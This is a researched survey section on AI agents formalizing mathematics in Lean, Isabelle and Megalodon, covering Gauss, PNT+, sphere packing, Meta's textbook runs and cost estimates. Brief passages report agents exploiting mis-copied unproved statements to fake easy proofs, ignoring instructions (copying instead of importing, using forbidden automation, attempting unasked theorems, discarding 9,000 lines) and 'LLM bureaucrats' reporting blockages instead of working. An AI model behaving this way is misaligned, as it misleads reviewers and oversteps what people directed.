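Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a study in *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, although they did not time a person writing the formal proof. They wanted to verify an algorithm that the proof assistant Isabelle uses when it displays formulas.

Each part of a formula in Isabelle has a type, such as "natural number" or "list". Isabelle leaves out most type labels to keep the display readable, but if it leaves out too many, a user who pastes the formula back in can get a different one. For example, a pair (c, d) whose two parts must have the same type can come back as a pair whose types may differ. The algorithm that chooses which labels to show is supposed to keep just enough to prevent this. Nobody had proved that it did, and the version in Isabelle at the time had a bug that caused this error.

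A researcher spent about five days writing definitions and proofs on paper. Separately, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own version from the published descriptions and the program code. Its four drafts took a total of two hours of computing and one day of human review, and cost $70. The agent's version thus took about a fifth as much human time, but the researchers considered its fourth draft ready to formalize but not to publish, and they found the human version clearer. The person who wrote the human version had assumed that one of the two main properties, that no further label can be removed, was trivial, and saw that it needed a proof only after hearing about the agent's draft.

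A second agent then formalized both texts, and the researchers wrote no Isabelle code themselves. The costs were almost identical:

| Source text | Isabelle code | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1,938 lines | $139 |
| AI-written | 2,071 lines | $140 |

The AI-written text needed more human review. In the first run, the agent proved the two main theorems only in an abstract setting and did not apply them to the algorithm's actual output. It corrected this, but a second review found that one theorem was still about the set of labels the algorithm chooses instead of the formula it prints. A third run fixed that. The text also allows the algorithm to consider labels in any order, while the formal version uses one fixed order, and this mismatch remained despite repeated complaints from the reviewers.

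For the human-written text, one review was enough to find the problems, and one more run was enough to fix them. The most serious problem was an assumption about a function the agent had not yet defined. The assumption could have made it possible to derive a contradiction, but the agent's proof did not exploit it. The author had written the text with formalization in mind, which probably helped.

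This comparison shows that a more careful source text reduces the time people spend checking, even when it makes no difference to the computing bill. It does not show how much AI sped up the formalization, because nobody wrote either version by hand and Kappelmann and colleagues did not record the hours of review for this stage.

They also tested whether an agent could develop an idea from someone new to the problem. One of the researchers suggested that the problem was a case of a standard theory of greedy algorithms, which make the best available choice at each step. The agent worked out the details in under three hours and then formalized the new argument, for a total of $93. The researchers told the agent to import the existing Isabelle formalization of the standard theory, but it copied the definitions and lemmas into its own files instead.

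### Accounts from people who supervised an agent

In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), an engineer at Galois, a software verification company, describes using Claude Code to formalize a 2009 paper about programs that run several tasks at once. He had worked on the paper but largely forgotten it. The agent wrote a plan, and the engineer acted as its "project manager", asking for one stage at a time and writing almost no Lean. At the time of the post, the agent had written 2,535 lines and completed about half of the plan.

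The engineer thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. Each request took five to ten minutes, which was too short for him to do much else while he waited. Most errors needed only a little prompting to fix. The errors that took the most work to fix were rare misunderstandings that Lean did not detect because the code still compiled. The agent wrote its misunderstanding into the comments and relied on them in later steps, so the engineer had to work out which parts of the code depended on the mistake.

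He did not time himself or formalize the paper both ways, so this was an impression. Such impressions can be wrong. Galois mentions a study by the research organization METR in which software developers believed AI had made them more productive, but measurements showed they had become less productive.

By spring 2026, a University of Washington student with much less experience had finished a comparable project. The university's programming languages group, UW PLSE, describes the work in a post titled *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*. The student had submitted a paper about how computers round numbers and wanted to check its eight theorems before replying to reviewers. Several concern double rounding, in which a computer rounds a number twice and may get a different answer from rounding it once. For example, 0.46 rounds to 0.5 and then to 1, but rounding it directly to a whole number gives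 0.

The student's only training in proof assistants was one course. Claude Opus 4.7 did the work in Lean, starting from the paper and a plan that the student had reviewed:

- In less than an hour, it had proved about half of the theorems, one with a small change.
- After about half a workday, it had written nearly 2,000 lines. Five theorems were done, two had extra assumptions that were not in the paper, and one had no proof.
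- After nearly two workdays, it had proved all eight. The code had grown to more than 5,000 lines, and the work had used over a third of the student's weekly token allowance.

The student found the extra assumptions while checking the code and asked the agent to remove them. After several failed attempts, the agent produced a counterexample showing that the paper's definition of one rounding method was incomplete. The student and a co-author corrected the definition. A second counterexample then showed that one theorem did need an extra condition, though a weaker one than the agent had added. The agent spent most of its time on problems of this kind. It is hard to call that time overhead from using AI, because anyone formalizing the paper by hand would have had to solve the same problems.

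There is also no obvious human time to compare with the two workdays, because the student would probably not have formalized the paper without an agent. Galois points out that until recently, someone in this position had to learn formalization, find an interested expert or give up. AI made formalization possible for such people, which a ratio of hours does not measure.

Agents can also work with much less supervision, but they may then take longer. After Tao published a video of himself using Claude Code, Thomas Kahle, a mathematics professor in Magdeburg, replied that people could be far less hands-on. Kahle had given the agent one of his old papers and intervened as little as possible. After two weeks it had finished the first theorem. Kahle did not say how much of his own time this took, but it may have been only a small part of the two weeks.

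Ilin (2026) came closer to recording the human effort, reporting that he gave his agents 229 prompts during a ten-day project in March. That count doesn't show how long he worked, because a prompt can take ten seconds or an hour to prepare. The models cost about $6,300.

### Two volunteer projects, before and after capable agents

The Equational Theories Project is easily misread as a success for language models. Volunteers launched it in September 2024 and reached its main goal on 14 April 2025, with more than 22 million formally verified answers. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 34 authors including Tao, describes the work.

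The project studied magmas, which are sets with one operation, written ◇, that need not obey any rules. A law is an equation such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The volunteers took the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and asked, for every ordered pair, whether every magma that obeys the first law also obeys the second. That gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

Most of the answers came from logic and older kinds of automation. About 8.2 million of the implications are true, but only 10,657 needed a direct proof. The rest followed from those, for instance because A implies C whenever A implies B and B implies C. Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by fixed logical rules and predate language models by decades, could prove enough implications to imply all the other true ones. To refute the false ones, volunteers had computers search for counterexamples among small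 multiplication tables and simple formulas. People then worked on about two dozen hard cases, one of which took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

The paper's list of main methods does not include language models. The paper has a separate section of about two pages on AI and machine learning, compared with 13 pages on proof automation. The project is therefore evidence of what volunteers can do with older automation and a proof assistant that checks every contribution.

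Tao's next large project used much more AI. He launched it in 2025 to formalize a network of papers that give exact numerical bounds on the distribution of prime numbers. Many of these papers depend on one another's constants, so an error in one can spread to others. In his May 2026 slides, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, Tao says the project is well suited to heavy AI use because the calculations are tedious and few people would compete to do them.

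According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao reported a sudden change on 21 June 2026, writing that AI had completed, within hours, almost every task he had posted in the past few weeks. Volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had previously taken weeks to claim and finish similar tasks.

A task that took four hours instead of two weeks finished 84 times sooner. But if a volunteer would have worked on it for only ten hours during those two weeks, AI saved at most ten hours of work, minus the time someone spent reviewing the result.

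The standard of the finished work matters too. Tao ranks the project's code as "prototype-level", two grades below Mathlib. He also warns in his slides that AI tools often exploited statements that contributors had copied incorrectly from the literature and left unproved. Anything follows from a false statement, so a tool could use one to "prove" a difficult result almost immediately, and some very fast completions were therefore invalid. Reviewers usually noticed because the proof was suspiciously easy, but in a few cases they realized only when later results also became too easy.

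Tao did not see the same gain in his research as a whole. In March 2026 he said, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, that AI had made his papers richer, with more graphics, code and literature research, but that a paper without those additions would not be much faster to produce than before. In the number theory project, the AI-written proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones and often worked at the wrong level of generality. An expert found similar faults in a Claude Code proof of a theorem in algebraic geometry. By June, reading and organizing the proofs had become the bottleneck in the number theory project.

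## Agents that finished projects people had begun

The best-known claims of a large speedup concern Gauss, an agent from the startup Math, Inc. (formerly Morph). In September 2025 the company announced that Gauss had proved a strong form of the prime number theorem in Lean in three weeks, after volunteers had spent 18 months on a weaker form. By the end of January 2026 Gauss had also finished, in five days, a proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions that a team of mathematicians had begun almost two years earlier. Gauss built on other people's work both times, so comparing only the dates gives it credit for some of their work.

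### Three versions of the prime number theorem

The prime number theorem describes how common primes are among large numbers. A convenient way to state it gives every power of a prime p the weight log p and adds up the weights of all prime powers up to x. The total, written ψ(x), is close to x, and the versions of the theorem differ in how close:

- **Weak:** ψ(x) ÷ x approaches 1 as x grows.
- **Medium:** the gap between ψ(x) and x is at most a constant times x · exp(−c(log x)^(1/10)), for some positive number c.
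- **Strong:** the same, with the exponent 1/2 in place of 1/10.

The change of exponent makes the error bound much smaller. If x has 445 digits, log x is about 1,024, which has a tenth root of 2 and a square root of 32. Ignoring constants, the error bound is about 14 per cent in the medium version and about one part in 80 trillion in the strong version.

The medium and strong proofs both express ψ(x) as an integral involving the Riemann zeta function and shift the path of integration to the left. Crossing the point s = 1 produces the main term, x. The further left the path can go without meeting a zero of the zeta function, the smaller the remaining error. Elementary estimates are enough for the medium version, but the strong version needs more tools from complex analysis, including the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, which bounds a function on a disc using its real part on a larger disc.

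Kontorovich and Tao started the volunteer project, PNT+, on 31 January 2024. According to Kontorovich's *Workshop on PNT+*, the volunteers had proved the weak version by 8 April, helped by Michael Stoll's earlier work, which had reduced the theorem to one missing result. Later that month, Kontorovich (2024) wrote in *Update* that he was setting the strong version aside because his method for it required too long a detour from the project's larger goal, the Chebotarev density theorem.

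The medium version came next. The Simons Foundation credits its June 2025 workshop with the formal proof of "the prime number theorem" without naming a version, but Kontorovich's slides for the participants set out the medium one. They did not quite finish it there, as Irving (2025) wrote in *Things to work on* on 5 July that the medium version was very close. The Lean community's *PrimeNumberTheorem+*, an index of the project's discussions, lists a thread called "MediumPNT is Done!" with a last message on 29 July. The 18 months therefore led to the medium version, not the strong one that Gauss reached in three weeks.

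### How much work 18 months represents

Dividing 18 months by three weeks gives a speedup factor of about 26. When Math, Inc. announced the result, Jason Rute, a researcher in AI for theorem proving, thought this comparison was unfair because PNT+ was partly a way for people to learn Lean.

The volunteers also worked far fewer hours than 18 months suggests, because they had only a few hours free each weekend. At four hours a weekend, one volunteer would work about 310 hours in 18 months, or less than eight full-time weeks. There were also quiet periods. In September 2024 Kontorovich apologized in *restarting progress* for a long delay, though he and Vláďa Sedláček had spent the summer proving bounds on the zeta function.

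Several people contributed, so the project's total was well above 310 hours, but there appears to be no record of the total. Ten people working on the theorem for all five days of the workshop would have put in 400 hours, more than a single weekend volunteer did in 18 months. The workshop had 57 participants, but not all of them necessarily worked on this theorem.

Other people had formalized the theorem much faster. Carneiro (2016), in *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem*, gives dates for his work in the proof assistant Metamath. Kontorovich, in his slides, mentions an Isabelle proof of the strong version by Shuhao Song and Bowen Yao.

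| Who and when | Version | Elapsed time | Main head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carneiro, Metamath, 2016 | Weak, plus Dirichlet's theorem on primes | About 7 weeks | A textbook proof |
| PNT+ volunteers, Lean, 2024 | Weak | 68 days | Stoll's work |
| Song and Yao, Isabelle, 2024 | Strong | About a month | A large complex-analysis library |
| PNT+ volunteers, Lean, 2024–2025 | Medium | 18 months | Their own weak version |
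| Gauss, Lean, 2025 | Strong | 3 weeks | A human blueprint and PNT+ code |

Song and Yao are the best comparison because they proved the same version of the theorem as Gauss. They took a month, so Gauss was about 1.4 times as fast. This somewhat understates Gauss's speed, since Isabelle had a much larger library of complex analysis to build on than Lean did, but 1.4 is still far below 26.

### What Gauss had to start from

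Math, Inc. describes the result as about 25,000 lines with some 1,100 theorems and definitions, produced with "targeted human scaffolding". In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Poiroux (2025) explained to Lean users that people wrote the blueprint, although a language model supplied some of the informal proofs. The blueprint was so detailed that many of its lemmas would be unstated steps in an ordinary paper.

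When Gauss could not prove a statement, it returned an analysis of why. Sometimes the formal version was a mistranslation, the step was too large, or the informal statement was wrong. A mathematician then corrected the text or added intermediate statements. One lemma about an antiderivative ended up with a network of smaller lemmas beneath it. According to Kontorovich, Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. broke the proof into steps, and Gauss translated and proved them.

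Math, Inc.'s staff also checked the most important formal statements by hand. A few times Gauss mistranslated a lemma and then used the mistranslated version in later steps, and a person had to intervene. Gauss needed less help as the project went on, and the steps in the blueprint became larger towards the end.

The volunteers' code also gave Math, Inc. a head start. Gauss wrote four of the files, but Math, Inc. adapted three more from PNT+, changing statements to fit the new exponent and using Gauss to repair the proofs. Maksym Radziwill, a number theorist who contributed to PNT+, recognized large parts of the medium proof in the result.

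The day after the announcement, Kontorovich (2025) asked in *Merging with Morph* for a volunteer to bring the new proof into PNT+. He thought the project lacked only the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, which took up about 1,000 of the 22,000 lines he counted in the new proof. Alastair Irving replied that the project would need about half the code, because the strong version also requires a formula involving the zeros of the zeta function.

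The way the code was written made it harder to reuse. Lean users found very long proofs, duplicated lemmas and results that were already in Mathlib. Filippo Nuccio found neither of the two commands that people normally use to organize a large development around new concepts. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all basic. Irving reported that Math, Inc. had turned off most of the automatic style checks, including the one that catches unused variables, so some theorems had hypotheses they didn't need. Wrenna Robson was impressed that Gauss could do the work at all, but considered the code's abstraction and library interface close to useless.

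Volunteers therefore decided to write their own version using the new blueprint. Radziwill had a cleaner proof of Borel–Carathéodory by 6 October, and a sharper bound for a related result a week later. In January 2026 the volunteers were still working on the strong theorem, and the effort to make it part of PNT+ had taken at least four months. Rossi (2026), in *Math-Inc Pulls*, asked whether the project still wanted its own proof of a lemma that Gauss had already proved. Radziwill had one ready but had not submitted it, and his Borel–Carathéodory proof had been waiting at Mathlib for almost three months. Another contributor explained that the Borel–Carathéodory proof was not in the review queue because it had not yet been updated for a change in how Mathlib organizes its files.

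### Sphere packing in dimension 8

The second case began with a much larger human contribution. The sphere-packing problem is to find the largest fraction of space that non-overlapping balls of equal size can fill. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest arrangement in eight dimensions centres the balls on the points of a regular grid called the E₈ lattice, filling π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25 per cent.

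Her proof depends on a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. Suppose a suitably smooth function f, not zero everywhere, is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative. Then no packing can be denser than

f(0) ÷ f̂(0) × the volume of a ball of radius 1/2

Viazovska constructed a function for which this limit equals the density of the E₈ packing. She combined two functions, one that the Fourier transform leaves unchanged and one whose sign it reverses.

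Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on an exchange in Lausanne, began formalizing Viazovska's sphere packing proof with her in late February 2024. Viazovska wrote the first version of the blueprint herself. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choices the team made over the next two years. For instance, Viazovska's integrals do not depend on the exact path of integration, but Lean needs a definite path. The team chose paths with straight sides and right angles because Mathlib already had the relevant theorem for rectangles. They also replaced the last part of her proof with a more algebraic one by Seewoo Lee, which seemed easier to formalize.

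The project's maintainers write in the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project* that AI tools were helping before Gauss finished the proof. In autumn 2025 the team began accepting contributions made with Aristotle, and Math, Inc. used an earlier version of Gauss to fill 30 sorries, including a version of an integral that the team had struggled with for months. Math, Inc. then stopped replying for more than two months. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan in Pittsburgh and told him that Gauss had finished dimension 8.

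Gauss worked directly from the team's blueprint and code. In five days it expanded the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 and removed every sorry. One of the main gaps was the proof of how Viazovska's two pieces behave under the Fourier transform. The proof required moving a path of integration that touches the edge of the region where the functions are defined, and the team had not yet formalized a theorem that allowed this. Gauss also proved a general result about modular forms, the functions from which Viazovska built her pieces. This result was in the blueprint but was not strictly necessary for the theorem.

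The maintainers checked that Gauss had not changed any definitions and had used only Lean's standard axioms. They also looked for code that might have made Lean accept an invalid proof, and David Renshaw ran a separate checker over the proof.

### The speedup when the planning counts

Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* reports the team's estimate that dimension 8 would have taken six more months with existing tools. It took five days, which implies a speedup of about 36 times for the last part of the project.

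The speedup for the whole project was much smaller, at roughly 1.3 times. The project had been running for about 23 months when Gauss finished it, and the team estimated that it would otherwise have taken about 29. This follows Amdahl's law, since Gauss sped up only part of the work. The figure is rough because students and academics worked on the project alongside other commitments, and the 23 months included help from AI. The remaining six months were also a forecast, and it is unclear whether the team expected to have tidy code at the end of them.

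Gauss's code was untidy. Hariharan and colleagues found separate proofs of trivial facts, such as 4 = 2 + 2, and single proofs hundreds of lines long. A further pass cut the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000, and they report that this was harder than generating the proof. In April 2026 they were still working out how closely Gauss had followed the intended argument, and thought they might replace some parts.

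### What dimension 24 adds

Viazovska and four collaborators had also solved the problem in 24 dimensions, where the best arrangement uses the Leech lattice. Gauss had no human blueprint for this case. Math, Inc. gave it the original paper, and it searched the literature for other results it needed. Han had asked for Hariharan's help with this case at the January meeting, but Gauss completed the formalization while the mathematicians were still checking dimension 8. The company's announcement gives the time as two weeks, but *Scaling up autoformalization* (Lichtman, 2026) places the work in the week after dimension 8.

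Published line counts for the two proofs conflict. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* gives about 120,000 lines for dimension 24. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) gives more than 200,000 for the same proof, but Math, Inc. uses about 200,000 for the two dimensions together. The company's figure fits the other counts much better:

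| What the count covers | Lines |
|---|---|
| Dimension 8, before Gauss's five days | About 20,000 |
| Dimension 8, after them | About 80,000 |
| Dimension 8, after compression | About 60,000 |
| Dimension 24 | About 120,000 |
| Both dimensions, at their largest | About 500,000 |
| Both dimensions, as released | About 200,000 |

EPFL seems to have reported the combined total for dimensions 8 and 24 as the figure for dimension 24 alone. Adding 120,000 lines to the 60,000 or 80,000 for dimension 8 gives 180,000 or 200,000. Math, Inc. says that dimension 24 raised the total from 70,000 to about 200,000 lines, which implies about 130,000 for that dimension.

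The dimension 24 project is better evidence than dimension 8 that an agent can take over planning. People had spent much of the dimension 8 project deciding how to divide up the proof, and Gauss divided up the longer dimension 24 proof by itself. But the 24-dimensional proof uses similar techniques and, as Avigad (2026) notes in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, builds on the 8-dimensional result. Gauss could therefore use existing definitions of packings and their density, and the formal theory of modular forms that people and Gauss had already developed.

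Nobody seems to have estimated how long people would have needed for dimension 24 from the same starting point, so the speedup can't be calculated. Giving Gauss only Mathlib and Viazovska's paper for dimension 8 would have shown how much the team's groundwork helped. Hariharan and colleagues' paper, which Poiroux co-authored, states that Gauss used the human blueprint and code, although his account in *Scientific American* of using Viazovska's proof as a test could suggest otherwise.

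The team had tried to arrange a fairer test in late 2025. They planned to choose three tasks from the project, give AI systems the informal proofs and the existing code, and run the systems themselves with a time limit. Only one company was interested and able to give them access to its model, so they postponed the test.

### The cost to the people involved

Hariharan told *Scientific American* that his team had planned to use part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis before Gauss completed it. Song, a volunteer on the prime number theorem project PNT+, had agreed to formalize Borel–Carathéodory, and Kontorovich apologized to him for being "scooped" when Gauss formalized it first.

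The sphere-packing team had taken Math, Inc.'s silence as a loss of interest. Avigad, who is Hariharan's doctoral supervisor, writes that the company chose to work in secret. Poiroux says the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. He acknowledged that this might have looked like deliberate secrecy from outside, said the company had not fully considered the consequences, and promised to be more careful in future.

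Avigad's larger concern was that people would think the project was finished. Mathematicians already knew that Viazovska's theorem was correct, so he considered the formal proof on its own "close to worthless". The team, mostly early-career researchers, wanted to understand the mathematics better and build a library for later work. If Math, Inc. took the credit and moved on, no one would have much reason to do the remaining revision. But the company shared the credit in a joint announcement and agreed to help improve the code in public. In March 2026, Avigad described the Lean community as cautiously optimistic.

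### PrimeGapsLib

Axiom Math built PrimeGapsLib (2026), a Lean library on bounded gaps between primes, and later organized the code as part of the same project. The central theorem in this area states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than some fixed number. Aanegola, Alfarano and Charton describe the process in *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*.

The team first wrote the proof as a blueprint, with a separate entry for every definition, lemma and theorem. Each entry has a precise statement and a list of the earlier results it uses, which gave the team an order for formalizing them. AxiomProver then wrote the Lean proofs. Finally, the team reviewed the code and used the company's own software to organize it into a library. In the strong prime number theorem project, volunteers had done much of this last step.

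The account comes from the developers, so a better test of the library will be whether number theorists outside Axiom build on it. AxiomProver built on Mathlib and on PNT+, the project whose 18 months of work were compared earlier with Gauss's faster work.

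## Textbooks and research papers formalized by teams of agents

Gauss mostly worked from a blueprint or code that people had already written. In 2026 several groups instead gave agents an ordinary textbook and had them write everything, including the definitions. In the best documented of these runs, at Meta, about 30,000 agents formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) puts the cost at about $100,000, or $200 a page.

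The book was Darij Grinberg's introduction to algebraic combinatorics, which uses algebra to solve counting problems. They chose it because Mathlib could already express its results but contained few of them, and because the book proves almost everything it uses. Books that need new foundations were much harder to formalize in later runs.

### How the Meta system divided the work

In an early version, one agent wrote all the definitions and statements and then launched a helper for each proof. This worked for a short paper or a single chapter, but the supervising agent could not keep track of anything longer. The researchers then copied the way programmers share a project. They used Git, a version-control program that records every change and lets each contributor work on a separate copy, called a branch. All the agents ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, with different instructions:

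- **Sketchers** took a chapter and wrote its definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each proof.
- **Provers** took one unproved theorem each and tried to prove it. They could also report that a statement looked wrong or that a lemma was missing.
- **Reviewers** checked every proposed change. One compared the statements with the book, and another checked naming, documentation and the library interface.
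- **Maintainers** took a problem from a shared list, such as duplicated code or a proof that needed a better definition, and could edit many files to fix it.

Three smaller groups looked for new problems, closed solved ones and tracked progress.

An agent worked on its own branch and submitted a small change, typically about 100 lines. The reviewers approved it, rejected it or sent it back with comments, for up to ten rounds of review. Approved changes went into a merge queue, which added them to the shared version one at a time and only if the whole project still compiled. The list of problems was a folder of short text files in the same project, so agents could leave messages for one another with the tools they used for code.

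By the end of the week the project had about 130,000 lines and proofs of all 340 targets, which were the book's important definitions and theorems, as picked beforehand by a language model. The agents had no internet access, so they could not copy an existing formalization.

Maintainers used 54 per cent of the tokens, provers 30 per cent and reviewers only 6 per cent. Machine review was not reliable enough to replace human review. At one point the project contained two conflicting definitions of the same construction, both wrong. The researchers themselves checked only a sample of the important statements.

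### How firm the cost estimate is

At every turn of a conversation, the model rereads everything that came before. Including this repeated text, the agents read 83 billion tokens and wrote 561 million, which would cost $430,000 at full price. The model's provider charges a tenth as much for text cached (stored) from earlier turns, but Meta did not log how often the agents used cached text.

Gloeckle and colleagues therefore estimated the discount. If every conversation had T turns of equal length, caching would reduce the price of the input to this share of the full price:

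share = 0.1 + 6 ÷ (T + 1)

The 0.1 is the cost of rereading stored text, and the other term is the cost of reading and storing each new piece once. The average conversation had 54.8 turns, which gives a share of 21 per cent, so the input costs about $86,000 instead of $416,000. The output adds $14,000, for a total of about $100,000. Applying the formula to each role separately gives about $91,000, so using one average for all agents makes little difference. The estimate would be too low if agents often waited so long between turns that the stored text expired.

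The comparison with human cost is much weaker, because Gloeckle and colleagues give no salary or number of hours. They conclude that the run costs no more than a team of experts, but earlier in the paper they write only that its cost approaches the human price and may undercut it.

The older rules of thumb that Bernstein quotes allow a rough check. At half a page to a page a day, one expert would need 500 to 1,000 working days, or two to four years, to formalize 500 pages. At Hales's rate of a page a week, it would take about ten years. If an expert costs $100,000 a year, the work would cost between $200,000 and $1 million. At Hales's outsourced wage of $150 a page, it would cost $75,000.

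The claim is therefore plausible at expert wages, though nobody has tested it. The machine figure leaves out the pay of Meta's researchers, and an expert team would probably have written more reusable code. The gain in elapsed time is clearer, since by the same rules ten experts working full time would need 10 to 50 weeks for a book that the agents finished in one week.

### Where the computing was wasted

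Only a fifth of the tokens went to agents whose changes reached the shared version:

| Outcome | Agents | Share of tokens (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Change merged | 3,490 | 20 |
| Agent aborted, mostly in a restart | 6,120 | 52 |
| Agent reported that its task was blocked | 4,668 | 10 |
| No change submitted, for other reasons | 14,192 | 9 |
| Ten rounds of review without approval | 976 | 8 |
| Change approved but never merged | 589 | 2 |

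The 14,192 agents that submitted nothing probably include most of the 13,602 reviewers, whose job did not include submitting changes, so the figure probably overstates the number of failures.

Aborted agents were the largest loss. Eight machines shared one file system, which could not keep up with so many agents copying and compiling the project. Tasks timed out, and the researchers restarted the system several times, aborting agents that were still working.

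The merge queue caused further waste. By the time an approved change reached the front, the shared version was often different, so the agent had to update its work and queue again. Some agents eventually gave up and added the problem to the list. The system then launched another maintainer to deal with it, which made the queue longer.

Agents also started tasks that depended on unfinished work. They often noted the dependency in a file, but the system didn't use these notes, so it launched another agent on the same task. When the instructions emphasized documenting obstacles more, some agents became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", explaining why they were blocked instead of doing the work.

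The table does not show unnecessary proofs, because reviewers could approve them. Agents went against instructions by attempting exercises and theorems that the book only cites. For example, the book mentions Kasteleyn's formula for counting domino tilings, and agents began building the theory of Pfaffians, which are related to determinants, to prove it.

Gloeckle and colleagues expect that fixing these problems would make a run 3 to 10 times cheaper with the same model. The token counts better support the lower figure. Reviewers and the agents whose work was merged used 26 per cent of the tokens, so eliminating everything else would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.8. For a tenfold saving, these agents and reviewers would also have to use about 60 per cent fewer tokens. That is more plausible because some of the merged work was itself unnecessary.

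The researchers watched the run live and changed it a handful of times by rewriting prompts, adding roles, adjusting the review rules and repairing the software. They also paused it a few times to have separate agents write detailed reports on the remaining targets, and sometimes told those agents to investigate something suspicious. They deliberately did not study the proofs. They call their own input negligible but do not say how many hours it took. It included noticing when thousands of agents were stuck.

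### A slower run on books closer to Mathlib

A few weeks earlier, *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had reported a run of similar size. In about three weeks, the system produced 153,853 lines of Lean from 479 pages: 312 of real analysis, 140 of convex analysis and 27 from research papers. It first translated every definition and statement, with `sorry` as a placeholder for each proof, until the whole project compiled. Then it froze the statements and filled in the proofs.

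M2F kept an edit only if Lean reported fewer errors, or, in the proof stage, the same number of errors and fewer sorries. This stopped later edits from undoing earlier progress. But the rule cannot detect a formal statement that differs in meaning from the original. According to Gloeckle and colleagues, people had to review all the theorem statements.

Wang and colleagues write that such a project would typically take experts months or years, but Gloeckle and colleagues object that Mathlib already covers much of the same material. Part of the run's speed therefore came from earlier human work.

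### One topology textbook, formalized cheaply

A single agent can formalize a lot of mathematics for very little money. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes a project to formalize 241 pages of James Munkres's textbook *Topology* in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant with a small library. A script checked the agent's screen every minute and, if nothing had changed, sent the same prompt telling the agent to reread its instructions and continue. Urban estimates that the script sent this prompt 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks.

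Those two weeks of work cost about $100, half of a $200 monthly subscription. The same usage would have cost far more at the per-token list prices that companies pay. Urban's hourly readings of that cost rose by almost $900 in under three days, which would come to about $4,400 over two weeks. Subscription prices are therefore a poor guide to how much computing a project needs, and list prices are a better basis for comparison.

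The order of the textbook caused one long detour. Munkres proves the Tietze extension theorem in section 35 using facts about infinite sums of functions, but he defines complete metric spaces only in section 43. The agent's rules discouraged it from using later material early. It worked out the first 12 terms of the infinite sum one by one instead of handling the sum in general, and the unfinished proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408 in almost four hours. The agent then moved the necessary theory earlier and finished the proof, which is 10,369 lines long, including about 6,000 useless lines.

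Urban was on the 14th version of his instructions by then. One rule told the agent never to throw away useful work, because it had once discarded 9,000 lines by restoring an old backup. By 18 February 2026 the project had more than 350,000 lines and was still unfinished.

Urban and three colleagues then completed the same 39 sections in the proof assistant Isabelle. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 active days, 85,472 lines and 806 proved results, including all 156 numbered results in the source. The agent outlined each proof with `sorry` in place of each step's proof, and Isabelle's older automated provers then searched for the missing proofs. This division of labour and a larger library are probably the main reasons the Isabelle version is both shorter and complete.

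Claude Opus 4.6 did the second half of the work, which would have cost $8,895 at list prices but used about $160 of a subscription. People wrote 129 of the 764 messages to the agent in that phase, and the rest were automatic. In 59 of the 129, they told the agent to stop doing something, most often to stop using slow automation that they had already forbidden. Human reviewers later found that the theorems were correct but some definitions were too weak to reuse safely. Bryant and colleagues estimate that an expert would need days rather than weeks to make the repairs.

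They also mention a more hands-on approach, in which Paulson worked with Claude to prove the Urysohn metrization theorem, one of the book's major theorems, in about two and a half hours. His proof is 275 lines long, compared with 1,196 in the automated version, because he built on Isabelle's existing topology library, while the agent had written its own definitions.

### A market for proofs

Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban tried four agents at once on the other half of Munkres's book, about 200 pages of algebraic topology. *Agent Hunt* describes a simulated market in which agents earned bounties, in play-money tokens, for proving theorems. An agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying 10 per cent of its bounty, and could offer bounties of its own for lemmas it needed.

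In two days and 15 hours, the four agents wrote about 102,000 lines, or 39,000 a day. That is more than five times the 7,000 a day averaged by the single agent on general topology, which suggests that the different models and material affected the line count as well as the number of agents. The run used about $150 worth of subscriptions.

The market led to some cooperation among agents and some opportunism. Agents proved 114 tokens' worth of one another's lemmas and 279 tokens' worth of their own. An agent called Bob had written 3,716 lines of a nearly complete proof without reserving the theorem when another agent, Alice, replaced it with a complete proof and collected the bounty.

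Agents could not change the theorem statements and definitions, which kept them from making their tasks easier but also from correcting mistakes. For example, the definition of sine and cosine allowed them to be the constant functions 0 and 1. Brown and colleagues suspect that this mistake helped to block a central theorem about loops on a circle. Without that theorem, the proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem remained incomplete. The project as a whole was far from finished.

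### Twenty-six textbooks

With AutoformBot, the Meta group addressed several of the faults in its first run. The system produced the library that Rammal and colleagues describe in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*. An orchestrator agent reads the book and plans tasks in order of dependency, so that workers start only when the earlier results they need exist. The merge queue tests changes in batches. After a failed attempt, another agent writes a guide for the next worker on what went wrong.

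The researchers ran it for about a week on each of 26 textbooks and sets of lecture notes. People gave it between zero and a few messages of general advice a day. The system formalized 2,855 of 4,007 targets, or 71 per cent, but completed none of the books. The researchers stopped each run when further progress became too expensive.

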